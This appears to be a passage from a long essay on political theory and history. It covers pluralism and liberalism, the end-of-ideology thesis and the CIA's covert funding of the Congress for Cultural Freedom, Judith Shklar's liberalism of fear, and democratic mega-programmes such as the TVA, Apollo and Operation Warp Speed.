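Crowder later joined those trying to repair the argument from pluralism to liberalism. He now argued that people who face hard choices without a formula need to be able to judge for themselves. In *Value Pluralism and Communitarianism* he concludes that pluralism points to personal autonomy, and that pluralists should value community but be ready to question its traditions. The American theorist William Galston argued that since good ways of life are incommensurable, the state should let people choose among them. Richard Arneson rejects this in *Value pluralism does not support liberalism*, and his side seems stronger. Suppose the lives of a monk and a merchant can't be ranked, and a ruler forces merchants into monasteries. Anyone who objects must object to the force itself, since the merchants haven't been moved to a lower-ranked life, and so must already value liberty for some reason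 other than pluralism.

Pluralism supports a weaker conclusion about power. Berlin observed that where people agree on ends, only technical questions remain, which "experts or machines" can settle. If people disagree on ends, and no formula could make them agree, a ruler can't justify unchecked power by claiming to know the solution. Plato's philosopher-kings and Lenin's party both relied on that claim. The pluralist argument doesn't apply to a king who rules by custom and claims no special knowledge.

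John Gray, a British philosopher who admired Berlin, accepted pluralism and concluded that liberalism has no universal authority. In *Isaiah Berlin* (1995) and *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), he argued that different regimes can realise different goods, and that a traditional society which gives its members solidarity with some loss of liberty isn't making a mistake. Gray thought we should look for a *modus vivendi*, meaning terms on which different ways of life can coexist peacefully. He also set a minimum standard, which regimes that practise torture or genocide fail to meet.

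Gray is right that a pluralist can't condemn a society merely for having less liberty than Britain. But a single score for a whole society doesn't show who gives up liberty for the sake of solidarity. If the men of a village enjoy most of the solidarity and the women give up most of the liberty, the village as a whole hasn't chosen anything. A pluralist could respect the choice of a woman who stays because she values that life, but would not have that reason to respect a law that stops her from leaving.

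## The end-of-ideology thesis and covert funding of intellectuals, 1950–1967

By the mid-1950s several sociologists and political writers believed that most Western intellectuals had come to accept the modest, case-by-case politics that Berlin recommended. They spread this view partly through the conferences and magazines of the Congress for Cultural Freedom, an international association of anti-Communist intellectuals that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) secretly funded.

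### From Berlin to Milan

The Congress began as a conference in West Berlin that opened in June 1950, the day after North Korea invaded the South. The organisers wanted to answer the large "peace" conferences that Soviet-backed groups had been holding for artists and scientists. Arthur Koestler, a Hungarian-born novelist who had left the Communist Party in 1938, addressed the closing rally. *Hearts and Minds*, Warner's (1999) once-secret history for the CIA, quotes a Defense Department official who called the event "unconventional warfare at its best". President Truman was also pleased with it.

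That November the organisers made the Congress permanent. It moved to Paris, where Michael Josselson, who worked for the CIA, ran it until 1967. The CIA wanted to strengthen what it called the non-Communist left, so the Congress welcomed social democrats and New Deal liberals. By 1960 it had committees in 19 countries and six major journals. The best known was *Encounter*, which the poet Stephen Spender and the American journalist Irving Kristol, later a leading neoconservative, started in London in 1953. It printed poetry and fiction alongside political essays.

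Of the writers usually called Cold War liberals, the French sociologist Raymond Aron was the closest to the Congress for Cultural Freedom. He was an alternate member of its executive committee and helped plan its 1955 Milan conference. Arendt gave a paper there, and Berlin wrote for *Encounter* about the Russian intelligentsia. Popper, Oakeshott and Shklar played no prominent part.

The Milan conference, "The Future of Freedom", met from 12 to 17 September. An advance notice in the archive Indian Liberals lists Hayek, the American economist John Kenneth Galbraith and three Indian delegates among the participants. Kim (2020), in *The Party of Reform in the Doldrums*, recounts that Galbraith and the Labour politician Richard Crossman went to defend their parties' achievements against Hayek. Hayek found few allies. The American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset later recalled that socialists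 and conservatives had trouble finding anything to argue about, and that tempers rose mainly when someone sounded too favourable to Russia. The British historian Max Beloff (1955), in *L'Avvenire della Liberta*, reported that some participants left still doubting the meeting's usefulness. He did not share their doubts, though he suspected that anti-Communism alone was an inadequate bond.

### What the thesis claimed

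Edward Shils, a sociologist at Chicago, reported on the Milan conference in *Encounter* under the title "The End of Ideology?" By ideology he meant a comprehensive doctrine that has an answer for every question and demands remaking all of society, rather than any set of political beliefs. Shils thought such doctrines were losing their hold on Western intellectuals, who had seen what fascism and Stalinism did and no longer saw a simple choice between capitalism and socialism, because most Western economies mixed the two. He hoped that a "politics of civility" would replace ideological politics, as the sociologist Dennis Wrong notes in *Reflections on the End of Ideology*.

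Aron's *The Opium of the Intellectuals*, also from 1955, turned Marx's remark about religion against French Marxists. Aron argued that they believed in three myths: a single Left with one cause, a Revolution that would change everything, and a Proletariat with a mission to save mankind. He pointed out that a party can rule in the workers' name while denying actual workers a free trade union. In the last chapter he asked whether the ideological age was ending, and he closed by hoping for more sceptics who would doubt every model and utopia.

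Lipset went further in *Political Man* (1960), claiming that Western democracies had solved the fundamental political problems of the industrial revolution. Workers had won political rights and a say in industry, conservatives had accepted the welfare state, and the democratic left had learned that a more powerful state could endanger freedom. Lipset expected the class struggle to continue without red flags, as a dispute over wages and taxes.

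Shils, Aron and Lipset had all put a question mark after the phrase. Daniel Bell, an American sociologist who had joined a socialist youth league at 13, left it out of the title of *The End of Ideology* (1960). His version of the thesis combines a factual claim with a recommendation:

1. Western intellectuals now broadly agree on a welfare state, a mixed economy, decentralised power and political pluralism.
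2. They should give up total programmes and judge each issue on its merits.

The factual claim and the recommendation do not imply each other. A revolutionary could have accepted the factual claim and regretted that it was true. Aron made the recommendation in Paris, where many of the best-known intellectuals still admired the Soviet Union and the Communists were about to win a quarter of the national vote.

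Good evidence supported the factual claim in some countries. Britain's Conservatives had kept the National Health Service, and in 1959 the West German Social Democrats dropped Marxism from their programme. In the United States the agreement is harder to interpret, because universities had dismissed professors who refused to answer investigators' questions about Communist ties, so some people who disagreed with the consensus had good reason to keep quiet. The harmony at Milan is even weaker evidence, since the organisers had chosen the guests.

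Kristol thought the title of Bell's book misleading in his review, *Keeping Up with Ourselves* (Yale Review, 1960). He wrote that Americans wanted easy explanations of a confusing world as much as ever, and that only one ideology, the socialist ideal, had collapsed. That seems about right for the Western intellectuals Bell had in mind, but it is a much narrower claim than the end of ideology.

### A utopia that counts its costs

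In *The End of Ideology*, Bell compared an ideology to a vending machine that dispenses prepared formulas, but he thought people still needed utopias as visions of their potential. He wrote that "a utopia has to specify where one wants to go, how to get there", what the enterprise will cost, and who is to pay and why.

The conditions are useful because they exclude some plans and allow others, regardless of size. The Beveridge Report of 1942, which Oakeshott listed among the products of Rationalism, set out what workers, employers and the Treasury would each contribute to social insurance. Stalin's planners set targets for grain, but they never told Ukrainian peasants that they would die for the plan, or why they should.

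A planner's estimate of the sacrifices a plan requires can also be dishonest or mistaken, so publishing it protects people only if they can dispute it and refuse to make further sacrifices. Bell partly addressed this problem by insisting on free speech, a free press and the right of opposition. These conditions make his utopia quite different from the kind of blueprint Popper attacked, because the people making the sacrifices can stop it halfway.

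### What the CIA paid, and who knew

The acknowledgements in Bell's book also suggest how these ideas spread. Bell thanked the Congress, for which he had written three of the book's longer essays. He had worked for it in Paris in 1956–57 as director of international seminars. He also thanked Josselson for his "practical political wisdom".

The CIA sent its money through foundations, some genuine charities and others dummies it had set up. The Congress's main channel was the Farfield Foundation, whose president, Julius Fleischmann, came from a rich yeast-making family. Kristol remembered the trustees as so obviously wealthy that he readily believed they covered *Encounter*'s deficit of about $40,000 a year.

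According to Warner, the CIA's director approved over $28 million for the division in charge of such projects in the 1953 financial year. Most of this went to bodies such as the National Committee for Free Europe, and about $2.3 million went to cultural, labour and voluntary projects. In 1976 a Senate committee reported on 700 grants of more than $10,000 that 164 foundations, not including Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie, had made between 1963 and 1966. It found CIA money in at least 108 of the grants, and in nearly half of the grants for international activities.

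The CIA's covert funding became public in stages. Congressman Wright Patman exposed part of the network in 1964 while investigating foundations' taxes. In April 1966 the *New York Times* linked the Congress and *Encounter* to the CIA. The agency stopped funding the Congress that autumn, and the Ford Foundation took over. In February 1967 the National Student Association admitted taking CIA money, just before the California magazine *Ramparts* could publish the story. Within a week, reporters had linked the same foundations to dozens of other groups. In May Thomas Braden, who had run the CIA division, cheerfully confirmed in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the agency had placed people in the Congress and at *Encounter*. Spender resigned from the magazine in protest, and Josselson admitted his role and left the Congress later that year.

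It is harder to establish who had known. Warner thinks that Irving Brown, an American trade union official, was the only member of the seven-man executive committee of 1950 who did. Others guessed, including the critic Diana Trilling, Lionel Trilling's wife, who sat on the board of the Congress's American branch. *When Giants Walked the Land*, a review of her essays, quotes her as writing that she knew the parent body was "probably funded by the government" and believed that everyone else on the board knew it too. Berlin later wrote that he wouldn't have minded open American support, but he did mind that a magazine claiming to be independent had secretly relied on money from an intelligence service.

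### How much the CIA controlled

In *Who Paid the Piper?* (1999), the British journalist Frances Stonor Saunders argued that the CIA had acted as America's ministry of culture and had corrupted the free inquiry it claimed to defend. One of her examples is "America! America!", an attack on American life by the critic Dwight Macdonald. *Encounter* accepted it in 1958, then dropped it after the Paris office of the Congress for Cultural Freedom objected.

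The historian Hugh Wilford gave a different account in *The Mighty Wurlitzer* (2008). The title comes from a boast by Frank Wisner, who oversaw the early operations, that he could play his front groups like a theatre organ. Wilford argued that the groups had purposes of their own and often did not follow their funders' wishes. Macdonald's essay, for instance, soon appeared in *Tempo Presente*, the Congress's own Italian magazine.

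The American branch fits Wilford's account too. The CIA wanted it to keep quiet about Senator Joseph McCarthy, whose hunt for Communists might easily have turned on the agency, but in 1954 the branch helped publish a book comparing his methods to those of totalitarians. The CIA could do little except cut the branch off. It had more success against Melvin Lasky, the American editor who had helped organise the Berlin conference. Warner writes that Wisner refused to support the Congress unless Lasky left it, because his job with the American occupation authorities made him too conspicuous. Lasky left in 1950, but by the end of the decade he was co-editing *Encounter*.

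Wilford is probably right that the CIA seldom told anyone what to write, but Saunders's charge doesn't depend on whether it did. Warner, who dedicated his history to Josselson and is not hostile to the operation, writes that "no coercion was involved or necessary", because the CIA made money available to the right sort of American. He adds that a secret subsidy draws even an existing organisation's interests closer to the sponsor's.

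The choice of editor also affects what a magazine leaves out. In 1964, before the CIA's funding was exposed, the Marxist historian John Saville complained that readers of *Encounter*'s early volumes would never have guessed that German rearmament, Cyprus and Kenya were among the problems that most concerned the British. Britain was fighting colonial wars in both Cyprus and Kenya when those volumes appeared. An editor who sincerely thought communism the greatest danger to freedom would give less space to British prison camps in Kenya without being told to, and the CIA had good reason to pay for such an editor.

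### Whether secret money discredits an argument

The CIA did not invent the case against utopias. Popper's *The Open Society* (1945) and Oakeshott's *Rationalism in Politics* (1947) appeared before the Congress for Cultural Freedom existed. Even Lobster's *The Organising of Intellectual Consensus*, which treats the Congress as an instrument of American policy, accepts that the CIA promoted and manipulated views that people on the left already held. An argument is also no weaker because an intelligence service paid to publish it.

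But readers also use the number of people who hold a view as evidence for it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 100 writers are evenly split on whether total programmes are dangerous, and each publishes one essay a year. A secret patron then pays 25 of the writers who think such programmes are dangerous to write three more essays each per year. Readers now see 125 essays on that side and 50 on the other, so about 71% of the essays support a view that only half the writers hold. Every essay may be sincere and well argued, but readers will still overestimate how many writers hold that view.

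CIA funding damages the end-of-ideology thesis's factual claim, that Western intellectuals had come to agree, much more than its recommendation. Shils and Lipset offered the harmony at the Milan meeting as a sign of this agreement, but the CIA was paying the hosts to bring together people with roughly this outlook. Popper's argument about learning from mistakes and Berlin's about conflicting values, which support the recommendation, don't depend on how many intellectuals accept them.

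The operation also broke the Cold War liberals' own rule about power. A few officials influenced what people read in many countries, and neither the readers nor most of the Congress's executive committee could check this power, because they didn't know about it. Journalists eventually forced the government to stop, and in March 1967 President Johnson accepted a ban on secret federal support for the country's educational and voluntary organisations. Nobody could have forced a similar change in the Soviet propaganda budget, but the American secret had lasted for more than sixteen years. *Ramparts* got its story only because the student association's president had confided in a fundraiser, who later took it to the magazine.

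### Mills's letter

The American sociologist C. Wright Mills attacked the end-of-ideology writers years before the covert funding was exposed. In *Letter to the New Left*, addressed to a group of young British socialists, Mills (1960) traced the fashion to the Milan conference, *Encounter* and the circles around the Congress.

Mills wrote that the thesis was provincial because it described a few intellectuals in rich countries, and that an audience in Latin America, Africa or Asia would laugh at it. Seventeen African countries became independent in 1960, and their politicians were arguing fiercely about socialism and nationalism. His objection holds against anyone who applied the thesis to the whole world, but Bell had limited it to the West.

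Mills also called the end of ideology an ideology itself, and a complacent one, but he and Bell used the word differently. Mills counted any politically significant thought as ideological if it criticises or approves of institutions and the people who run them. Bell's praise for the mixed economy is ideological in that sense, but it isn't a total doctrine, which is what Bell meant by ideology, so he didn't contradict himself. Mills's accusation has more force against people who treated their own preferences as facts. Arendt had made a similar complaint in 1953 about ex-Communists who fought their old party in its own spirit.

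Mills's most interesting objection was that relying on piecemeal reform makes sense only if "the blind drift of human affairs is in general beneficent". The nuclear arms race was an obvious case of harmful drift. The United States went from about 300 nuclear warheads in 1950 to more than 18,000 in 1960 through a series of annual budgets, each of which looked like a limited response to the Soviet Union. A reformer who fixed one evil at a time might never have asked where the whole process was going.

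Popper could reply that the arms race was a specific evil, which governments could reduce by specific agreements, as they began to do with the test ban treaty of 1963. But someone first has to look at society as a whole to notice where it is heading. Mills complained that people now dismissed this kind of thinking as "utopian", and he accepted the label for his own work because he wanted to change the structure of institutions. Anti-utopians had no reason to object to the analysis, since a person can analyze a whole society without proposing a plan to remake it.

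Mills was much weaker on how to make the changes. He no longer expected the working class to lead them and looked to young intellectuals instead, but he didn't explain who would restrain these intellectuals if they won. In the same year he published a sympathetic book about the Cuban revolution, while Castro's government was closing the independent newspapers. Bell ended his book by warning about Cuba, quoting a reporter who saw hatred and intolerance destroying whatever middle ground had existed.

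### Bell's replies and the 1960s

In *Vulgar Sociology*, published in *Encounter* that December, Bell accused Mills of contradicting himself. Mills had written both that nothing essential had changed in America for fifty years and that the country had recently acquired a new structure of power. Bell's criticism of Mills's sociology was fair, but it didn't answer Mills's point about drift.

The next decade seemed to prove Mills right. Students in Berkeley, Berlin and Paris revived Marxism in several varieties, and in May 1968 millions of French workers went on strike. In *The End of Ideology Revisited (Part I)*, Bell (1988) denied that these events disproved his book. He pointed out that its subtitle limited it to the 1950s, and that he had noticed the young left's longing for ideology and predicted that new ideologies would come from the Third World. He also rejected Mills's comparison of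 Western liberals with official Soviet writers, recalling that Stalin's government had executed leading Jewish writers after the war.

Bell's reply defends the factual claim as he had stated it, since events after 1960 can't show that intellectuals disagreed in 1955, but it doesn't justify his confident tone in writing that the old passions were "spent". Aron was more candid in a 1977 essay that Bell quotes. No new system had replaced Marxism-Leninism, Aron wrote, but its decline had encouraged widespread social protest rather than the pragmatic politics that he and his friends had expected. Jewish Currents' *The Homeless Radical* describes how the revolts also shook Bell, who came to think that the consumer economy he had once celebrated was producing discontent.

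The civil rights movement undermined the thesis more than the student Marxists did. Four Black students began a sit-in at a lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, in February 1960, the year Lipset declared the fundamental problems solved. In Mississippi, fewer than one in ten Black adults were then registered to vote. Lipset's claim that the workers had won political citizenship was false for them, and they had hardly been part of the consensus Bell described.

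Yet most of the movement's leaders had no total programme. They wanted the vote, equal service at a lunch counter and an end to segregated schools, and they got people to risk their lives for these things. Bell had written that the "middle way" was without passion and suited only the middle-aged. The sit-ins suggest that he was wrong about that, and that people could follow his advice to abandon total programmes and still have large hopes.

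## Shklar from After Utopia to the liberalism of fear, 1957–1989

Bell and Lipset mostly welcomed the decline of total doctrines. Judith Shklar described the same decline at the same time, but she thought it had left Western political thinkers with almost nothing to say. Her first book, *After Utopia* (1957), grew out of a Harvard thesis called "Fate and Futility". She began it at 22 because she wanted to understand how Europe had reached such a dire state. In *A Life of Learning*, Shklar (1989) writes that none of the available explanations made sense to her and that most were updated nineteenth-century ideologies.

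### Romantic and Christian fatalism

Shklar used "radicalism" to mean the belief that people can improve themselves and, by acting together, their society. It did not require revolution or violence. She argued that Enlightenment thinkers had held this belief and that hardly any school of thought still did in the 1950s.

The romantics, writing around 1800, lost faith in politics early. They rebelled against the Enlightenment's confidence in reason, and Shklar thought existentialists such as Karl Jaspers and Albert Camus were their heirs. They saw the individual as a stranger in a world of crowds and machines. Someone who feels this way may despise society or withdraw from it, but has little reason to work on practical reforms such as housing laws.

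Christian fatalists, such as the English historian Christopher Dawson, held that European civilisation had depended on Christian faith and that totalitarianism came from losing it. If they were right, political reform could not help much, because legislation cannot restore faith. But the theory fits the facts badly. Church attendance was also falling in Britain and Sweden between the wars, yet both stayed democratic, and the Nazis won some of their highest vote shares in the Protestant countryside.

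Shklar thought this despair was understandable after so much war and terror. She objected when people turned it into a theory of why nothing could be done.

### Planners and philosophers as culprits

Shklar called the liberals who had given up hope "conservative liberals", with Hayek as the chief example. They believed that state economic planning led to tyranny. Hall (2023) notes in *Complacent and Conservative?* that she called their outlook a liberalism of defeat.

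The order of events supports her. Lenin's party seized power in 1917, years before it had a central plan. Hitler became chancellor after a depression in which German governments had mainly cut spending and wages. In both countries, comprehensive planning came after the dictatorship. This counts against treating planning as the usual road to dictatorship, though it doesn't refute Hayek's narrower argument about governments that try to direct all production.

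As Stephen Holmes recounts in the London Review of Books, Shklar put Talmon in the same group mainly because she took him to believe that democracy is inherently totalitarian. She also objected to the way such writers blamed philosophers for political disasters. She thought they exaggerated philosophy's power to change society, and she denied that a theory's supposed effects could show whether it was valid. Her point about validity is clearly right for factual theories. People used Darwin to justify neglecting the poor, and natural selection is still true. It is weaker for political proposals, because we want to know what people are likely to do with a proposal before we adopt it. (Holmes reads *After Utopia* as a study of fatalism in every camp, Moyn as an indictment of Cold War liberalism.)

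### Utopias that nobody was meant to build

Shklar's editors chose the title *After Utopia*, and many people assumed she had written a book about utopias. They invited her to conferences on the subject, so she read up on it and became, by her own account, "a minor expert".

*The Political Theory of Utopia* (Shklar, 1965) is about the ideal societies that writers described between Thomas More's *Utopia* of 1516 and the French Revolution. More's islanders own no private property and work six hours a day. More also attacks English landlords for evicting tenants to make room for sheep, and English courts for hanging thieves. Shklar argued that these utopian writers wanted readers to judge their own societies by comparison. They gave no instructions for reaching the ideal society and did not expect anyone to build it.

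This reading conflicts with an influential theory by the sociologist Karl Mannheim. He divided political thought into ideologies, which defend the existing order, and utopias, which express the ambitions of rising classes that want to overturn it. Thomas More doesn't fit either category, because he criticised English society severely and later served the king as Lord Chancellor.

Shklar considered Rousseau the last of the classical utopists. He described two ideal societies: Sparta, where a man is wholly a citizen, and a quiet village of nearly self-sufficient families, where he needs no public role. *Judith Shklar on the problem of political motivation* (2024) explains that in her view Rousseau thought either would cure the inner conflicts of modern people, but that neither was possible. He wanted readers to understand their condition even if they couldn't change it. Talmon, by contrast,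 had read Rousseau as giving the Jacobins a programme.

Shklar's argument makes it harder simply to equate utopia with terror, because the case against blueprints doesn't apply to a book that only helps readers see what is wrong with their own country. Marcuse had complained that people used the word "utopian" to defame their opponents. In "What Is the Use of Utopia?", an undated essay probably from the 1980s, Shklar similarly rejected the claim that every political reform is utopian and bound to end in despotism.

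But readers have borrowed from books that Shklar thought nobody was meant to carry out. In the 1530s Vasco de Quiroga, a Spanish judge in Mexico, founded a settlement for Indigenous people with rules taken from More's *Utopia*, including common property and the six-hour day. It lasted for generations and was much gentler than most of what Spain did in Mexico, though the residents had not chosen the rules. The Jacobins, who admired Rousseau and Sparta, resorted to terror. The books alone can't explain why the results were so different.

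### From too little hope to too much

In 1957 Shklar concluded that grand political theory was dead. When Berlin insisted that it would live as long as people argued about fundamental values, she thought this was nonsense. In 1989 she said of her forecast, "In this I was wrong." She had changed her mind mainly because of John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), an account of what free and equal citizens owe one another. Shklar thought Rawls had shown how to criticise existing governments by a standard they could come closer to meeting, without designing a new society.

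Her main worry also changed, from despair in 1957 to excessive hope by the 1980s. She thought that people who were certain of a better future stopped judging for themselves who was the victim and who was the torturer, because they already had the answer from their doctrine.

The change in Shklar's position was smaller than it looks. In *After Utopia* she had asked for only a little utopian faith, and she went on criticising Hayek in books published in 1964 and 1990. Forrester (2011), in *Hope and Memory in the Thought of Judith Shklar*, objects to treating the late essay "The Liberalism of Fear" as a summary of her whole career. In that essay Shklar called her position "nonutopian". She had given up the belief that political theory needs utopian faith, but she never held that utopian thinking must end in totalitarianism.

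### Fear of officials, whatever they intend

While reading the sixteenth-century essayist Montaigne, Shklar wondered what a political theory that "puts cruelty first" would be like. She explored the idea in *Ordinary Vices* (1984) and stated it most directly in "The Liberalism of Fear" (1989). She defined cruelty as the strong deliberately inflicting pain, mainly physical, on the weak for some purpose of their own. She argued that the fear of cruelty makes freedom impossible, because frightened people do whatever they think will keep them safe. She saw governments as the main danger, since they have the police, the prisons and the army.

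Shklar accepted that all governments have to use some coercion, but she wanted to prevent force that is arbitrary, unnecessary or outside the law. She assumed that some officials would behave lawlessly and brutally most of the time unless somebody stopped them. This assumption doesn't depend on what the officials are trying to achieve, so it applies just as much to governments with admirable aims.

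Popper had argued that institutions should limit the damage bad rulers can do. Shklar extended this concern to officials at every level, including those voters never see. From 1972 to 1991, Chicago detectives under Jon Burge tortured more than a hundred suspects, nearly all of them Black men. The city had elections, courts and a free press throughout, but none of these protected suspects who were alone in a room with the detectives.

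Shklar's remedy, taken largely from Montesquieu, was to keep dividing and subdividing political power. She wanted officials to use force only through known legal procedures, and she relied on voluntary associations to check both the government and other powerful bodies. She defended private property partly because it disperses power, and she thought the law could limit property for the same reason.

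Shklar borrowed a phrase from Ralph Waldo Emerson to call this liberalism a party of memory rather than a party of hope. That means judging a proposed power more by what people have done with similar powers than by what its designers promise. *Judith Shklar's Ethos of Skeptical Vigilance* recalls that she warned against assuming fascism was dead the year communist governments fell across eastern Europe. But memory can also feed cruelty, and the memory of cruelty restrains people only if they also remember what their own side did. In June 1989 Slobodan Milošević used the anniversary of a battle fought in 1389 to stir up Serbian nationalism, and within a few years Serbian forces were murdering their neighbours.

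Shklar allowed cruelty only when it was needed to prevent something crueller. This exception is risky because torturers usually say that they are preventing something worse. In 1957, French officers in Algiers defended torturing suspects as the way to stop bombs in cafés. Shklar's own assumption about officials implies that they should not be allowed to decide for themselves when the exception applies.

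### Why nobody should be helpless

On 31 August 1962 Fannie Lou Hamer, a Black sharecropper in Mississippi, tried to register to vote. The owner of the plantation where she had worked for 18 years told her to withdraw her application or leave, and she left. He was not an official, but he could punish her without violence for using a political right, because he controlled both her work and her home.

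Cases like Hamer's explain why Shklar thought legal limits on government were not enough. Berlin had separated liberty from the conditions that make it usable, and she replied that "no door is open" where public and private intimidation prevail. In a 1991 lecture in Colorado, which Hall has brought back to attention, she objected to any concentration of social power that makes people afraid of losing their jobs, health care or education. She therefore favoured reducing social inequality, though she didn't demand equal incomes.

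In *American Citizenship* (1991) she went further and argued that the United States should guarantee the chance to earn a living wage to everyone who needs it. She based her argument on American history, in which slavery had made earning one's own living a mark of full citizenship. She did not think this guarantee was a universal human right or that courts should enforce it.

A state that provides jobs and benefits also has more officials whom people may fear. In the 1960s some American welfare offices sent investigators into mothers' homes at night to look for a man whose presence would end their benefits. The Supreme Court ruled in 1970 that officials must hold a hearing before cutting off a family's welfare payments. This reduced officials' power over families without taking away the payments. A state can therefore make people less helpless against poverty without making them helpless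 against its officials, but it must give as much attention to their right to object as to the size of their benefits.

### Whether fear gives any direction

Michael Walzer, a political theorist who shared most of Shklar's fears, doubted that fears alone could make up a politics. In *On Negative Politics*, he compared the liberalism of fear to a defensive wall and asked what it protected. If it protected only our lives, he argued, we might do better to surrender or hide. But people also defend their families, religions and plans, so he concluded that the liberalism of fear depends on a liberalism of hope.

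Walzer added that free individuals don't appear just because the threats are gone. Economists had expected entrepreneurs to emerge across eastern Europe as soon as governments lifted the old controls, but found fewer than they had hoped. People learn to use freedom through education and practice, and somebody needs a positive reason to provide these. He also thought that a theory of power must explain its uses as well as its dangers, and he cited the guaranteed employment that Shklar herself supported as one such use.

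The argument about surrender is the easiest to answer, because Shklar wanted to prevent fear as well as injury, and people who surrender to a tyrant remain afraid of him. Hall's broader reply is that she meant to offer a way of looking at politics from the position of the weakest, not a complete theory. People who adopt this view can also pursue more ambitious aims, provided these do not increase cruelty and intimidation. In *Conflict in Political Liberalism* (2020), Katharina Kaufmann also defends Shklar, arguing that the liberalism of fear supplies its own standard for criticising institutions.

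How much guidance "putting cruelty first" gives depends on what "first" means. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a city is deciding whether to hire jail inspectors or open a library. The first ten inspectors would prevent 100 beatings a year, the next ten would prevent 10 more, and the ten after that would prevent one. If preventing cruelty has absolute priority, the city must keep hiring as long as another inspector would prevent any beatings, and the library may never open. If avoiding cruelty is only a limit on what the city may do, it can open the library and hire no inspectors, because the library doesn't cause any beatings.

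Shklar can't have wanted either result. The sensible reading is that the first ten inspectors come before the library, but probably not the last ten. That is useful guidance, which many governments have failed to follow. But when the city should stop hiring depends on how much its citizens value libraries, so Walzer is right that fear alone can't settle the matter.

Shklar's definition of cruelty also leaves out unintended harm. The companies that put lead in petrol didn't do it in order to hurt children, so they were not cruel in her sense. In *The Faces of Injustice* (1990) she addressed such cases with the idea of passive injustice, which citizens and officials commit when they could prevent or relieve suffering and do nothing, whether or not anybody meant the harm. Avoiding passive injustice requires much more of citizens than restraining the police does, and Douglass (2023), in *Cruelty,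 Injustice, and the Liberalism of Fear*, concludes that the idea belongs to a distinct strand of her thought.

In the same book Shklar argued that the powerful have an interest in calling other people's injuries bad luck. She therefore wanted us to give some initial credit to people who say they have been wronged, even though some will turn out to be mistaken. Many of Burge's victims had told judges that detectives tortured them into confessing, and the judges believed the detectives.

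## What democracies achieved with large coordinated programmes, 1933–2021

D. G. Ritchie argued in 1896 that people who govern themselves have less to fear from an active state. Over the next 125 years elected governments ran or joined programmes far larger than any he had seen. Four famous examples are the Tennessee Valley Authority, the Apollo moon landings, the eradication of smallpox and Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to produce Covid-19 vaccines. All four met their main aims without leading to dictatorship, although officials in two of them treated some people very badly.

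### The Tennessee Valley

In May 1933 Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned corporation, to modernise one of the poorest regions in the United States. President Roosevelt wanted it to touch "all forms of human concerns". It built dams, roads and a 650-mile navigation canal, and also fought malaria, replanted forests and supplied farmers with cheap fertiliser. Of the four programmes, it came closest to a plan for remaking a society.

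Economists can measure the TVA's effects unusually well, because Congress considered six similar authorities elsewhere and political infighting stopped all of them. Kline and Moretti (2013), in *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push*, compared counties in the valley with similar counties that those authorities would have covered. Factory employment grew faster in the valley, and was still doing so forty years after the federal subsidies ended. Kline and Moretti estimated the long-run benefits to the whole country at $23.8 billion and the costs at $17.3 billion. The net gain came entirely from better infrastructure. Factories also benefited from being near one another, but other regions lost as much from this clustering as the valley gained.

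The TVA displaced an estimated 82,000 people to build its dams between 1933 and 1945, according to Southern Exposure's *Damming the Valley* (1995). Teaching American History's *Happy 90th Birthday, Tennessee Valley Authority* gives 125,000. At Norris in eastern Tennessee, the site of the first dam, farm owners received cash for their land. Tenants, who had no land to sell, received nothing, according to Loyola University Chicago's *Displacement*. Tenants and other renters made up about three in ten of the people removed.

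The government could have built the dams, compensated the tenants generously and still come out ahead. The net gain of $6.5 billion comes to about $79,000 for each of the 82,000 people, or $52,000 if the higher count is right.

Congress controlled the Tennessee Valley Authority's (TVA's) money and in 1959 made its power system pay for itself. Private shareholders challenged the TVA and lost in the Supreme Court in 1936. The tenants had much less influence, partly because Tennessee charged a poll tax that kept many poor people from voting.

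The TVA also tried to build a small ideal community, the new town of Norris. The TVA's first chairman, Arthur Morgan, wanted the town to be self-sustaining, with cooperative canneries and creameries, according to Loyola University Chicago's *New Town of Norris*. The TVA did not let Black families live there. Roosevelt had the power to dismiss Morgan and did so in 1938, after a long quarrel among the directors. In 1948 the TVA sold the town to a private company, which sold the lots to residents.

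### Apollo and Warp Speed

In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to fund a Moon landing before the end of the decade. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts Apollo's cost at $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. Apollo landed astronauts on the Moon six times, starting in July 1969. NASA ran the programme under an administrator whom the president could dismiss, and Congress voted on the money every year. Spending peaked in 1966, and in 1970 NASA cancelled the last planned landings to save money. NASA stated in its 1973 budget proposal that Apollo had accomplished its objectives and needed no more funds. Apollo had a goal that could be completed, unlike the fabrication of mankind that Arendt attributed to totalitarian rulers.

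Three astronauts died in January 1967 when their capsule caught fire during a ground test. Congress investigated, and NASA redesigned the capsule before flying another crew. Apollo also took money that the government could have spent on something else. The day before the first landing mission launched, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy brought poor families and two mule carts to the launch site to protest the spending. But the landings displaced no one, because the Moon was uninhabited.

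In the spring of 2020 the American health and defence departments set up Operation Warp Speed. It aimed to produce 300 million doses of Covid-19 vaccine, with the first ready in January 2021, according to *Operation Warp Speed*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. To save months, the programme had vaccines manufactured before the trials had finished, at the risk of wasting money if a trial failed. Officials did not need to know beforehand which vaccine was best, because they supported six candidates. If each had an even chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would work was 98%.

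The drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had the power to authorise the vaccines, and Warp Speed's managers did not. In autumn 2020 the FDA insisted on about two months of safety data, even though the White House wanted a faster decision. It authorised two vaccines that December and a third in February 2021. In April 2021 health officials paused use of the third for ten days after six recipients developed a rare clotting disorder. GAO's *HHS and DOD Transitioned Vaccine Responsibilities to HHS* (2022) reports that the government had committed at least $29.8 billion by September 2021 and that the two departments dissolved the operation by the end of that year.

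Researchers disagree about how many lives the vaccines saved. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimates that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths worldwide in its first year. John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated in 2025 that it prevented about 2.5 million from 2020 to 2024. Both estimates include vaccines that other countries developed, and Pfizer and its German partner would probably have produced theirs without Warp Speed, so nobody knows how many of these deaths the programme itself prevented.

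Some of the burden fell on people who could not vote in American elections. The United States ordered 1.7 billion vaccine doses for domestic use, about five per resident, and had donated 122.7 million by the end of September 2021. Watson and colleagues note that a vaccine shortage kept the world from reaching its coverage targets that year.

### How rival governments ended smallpox

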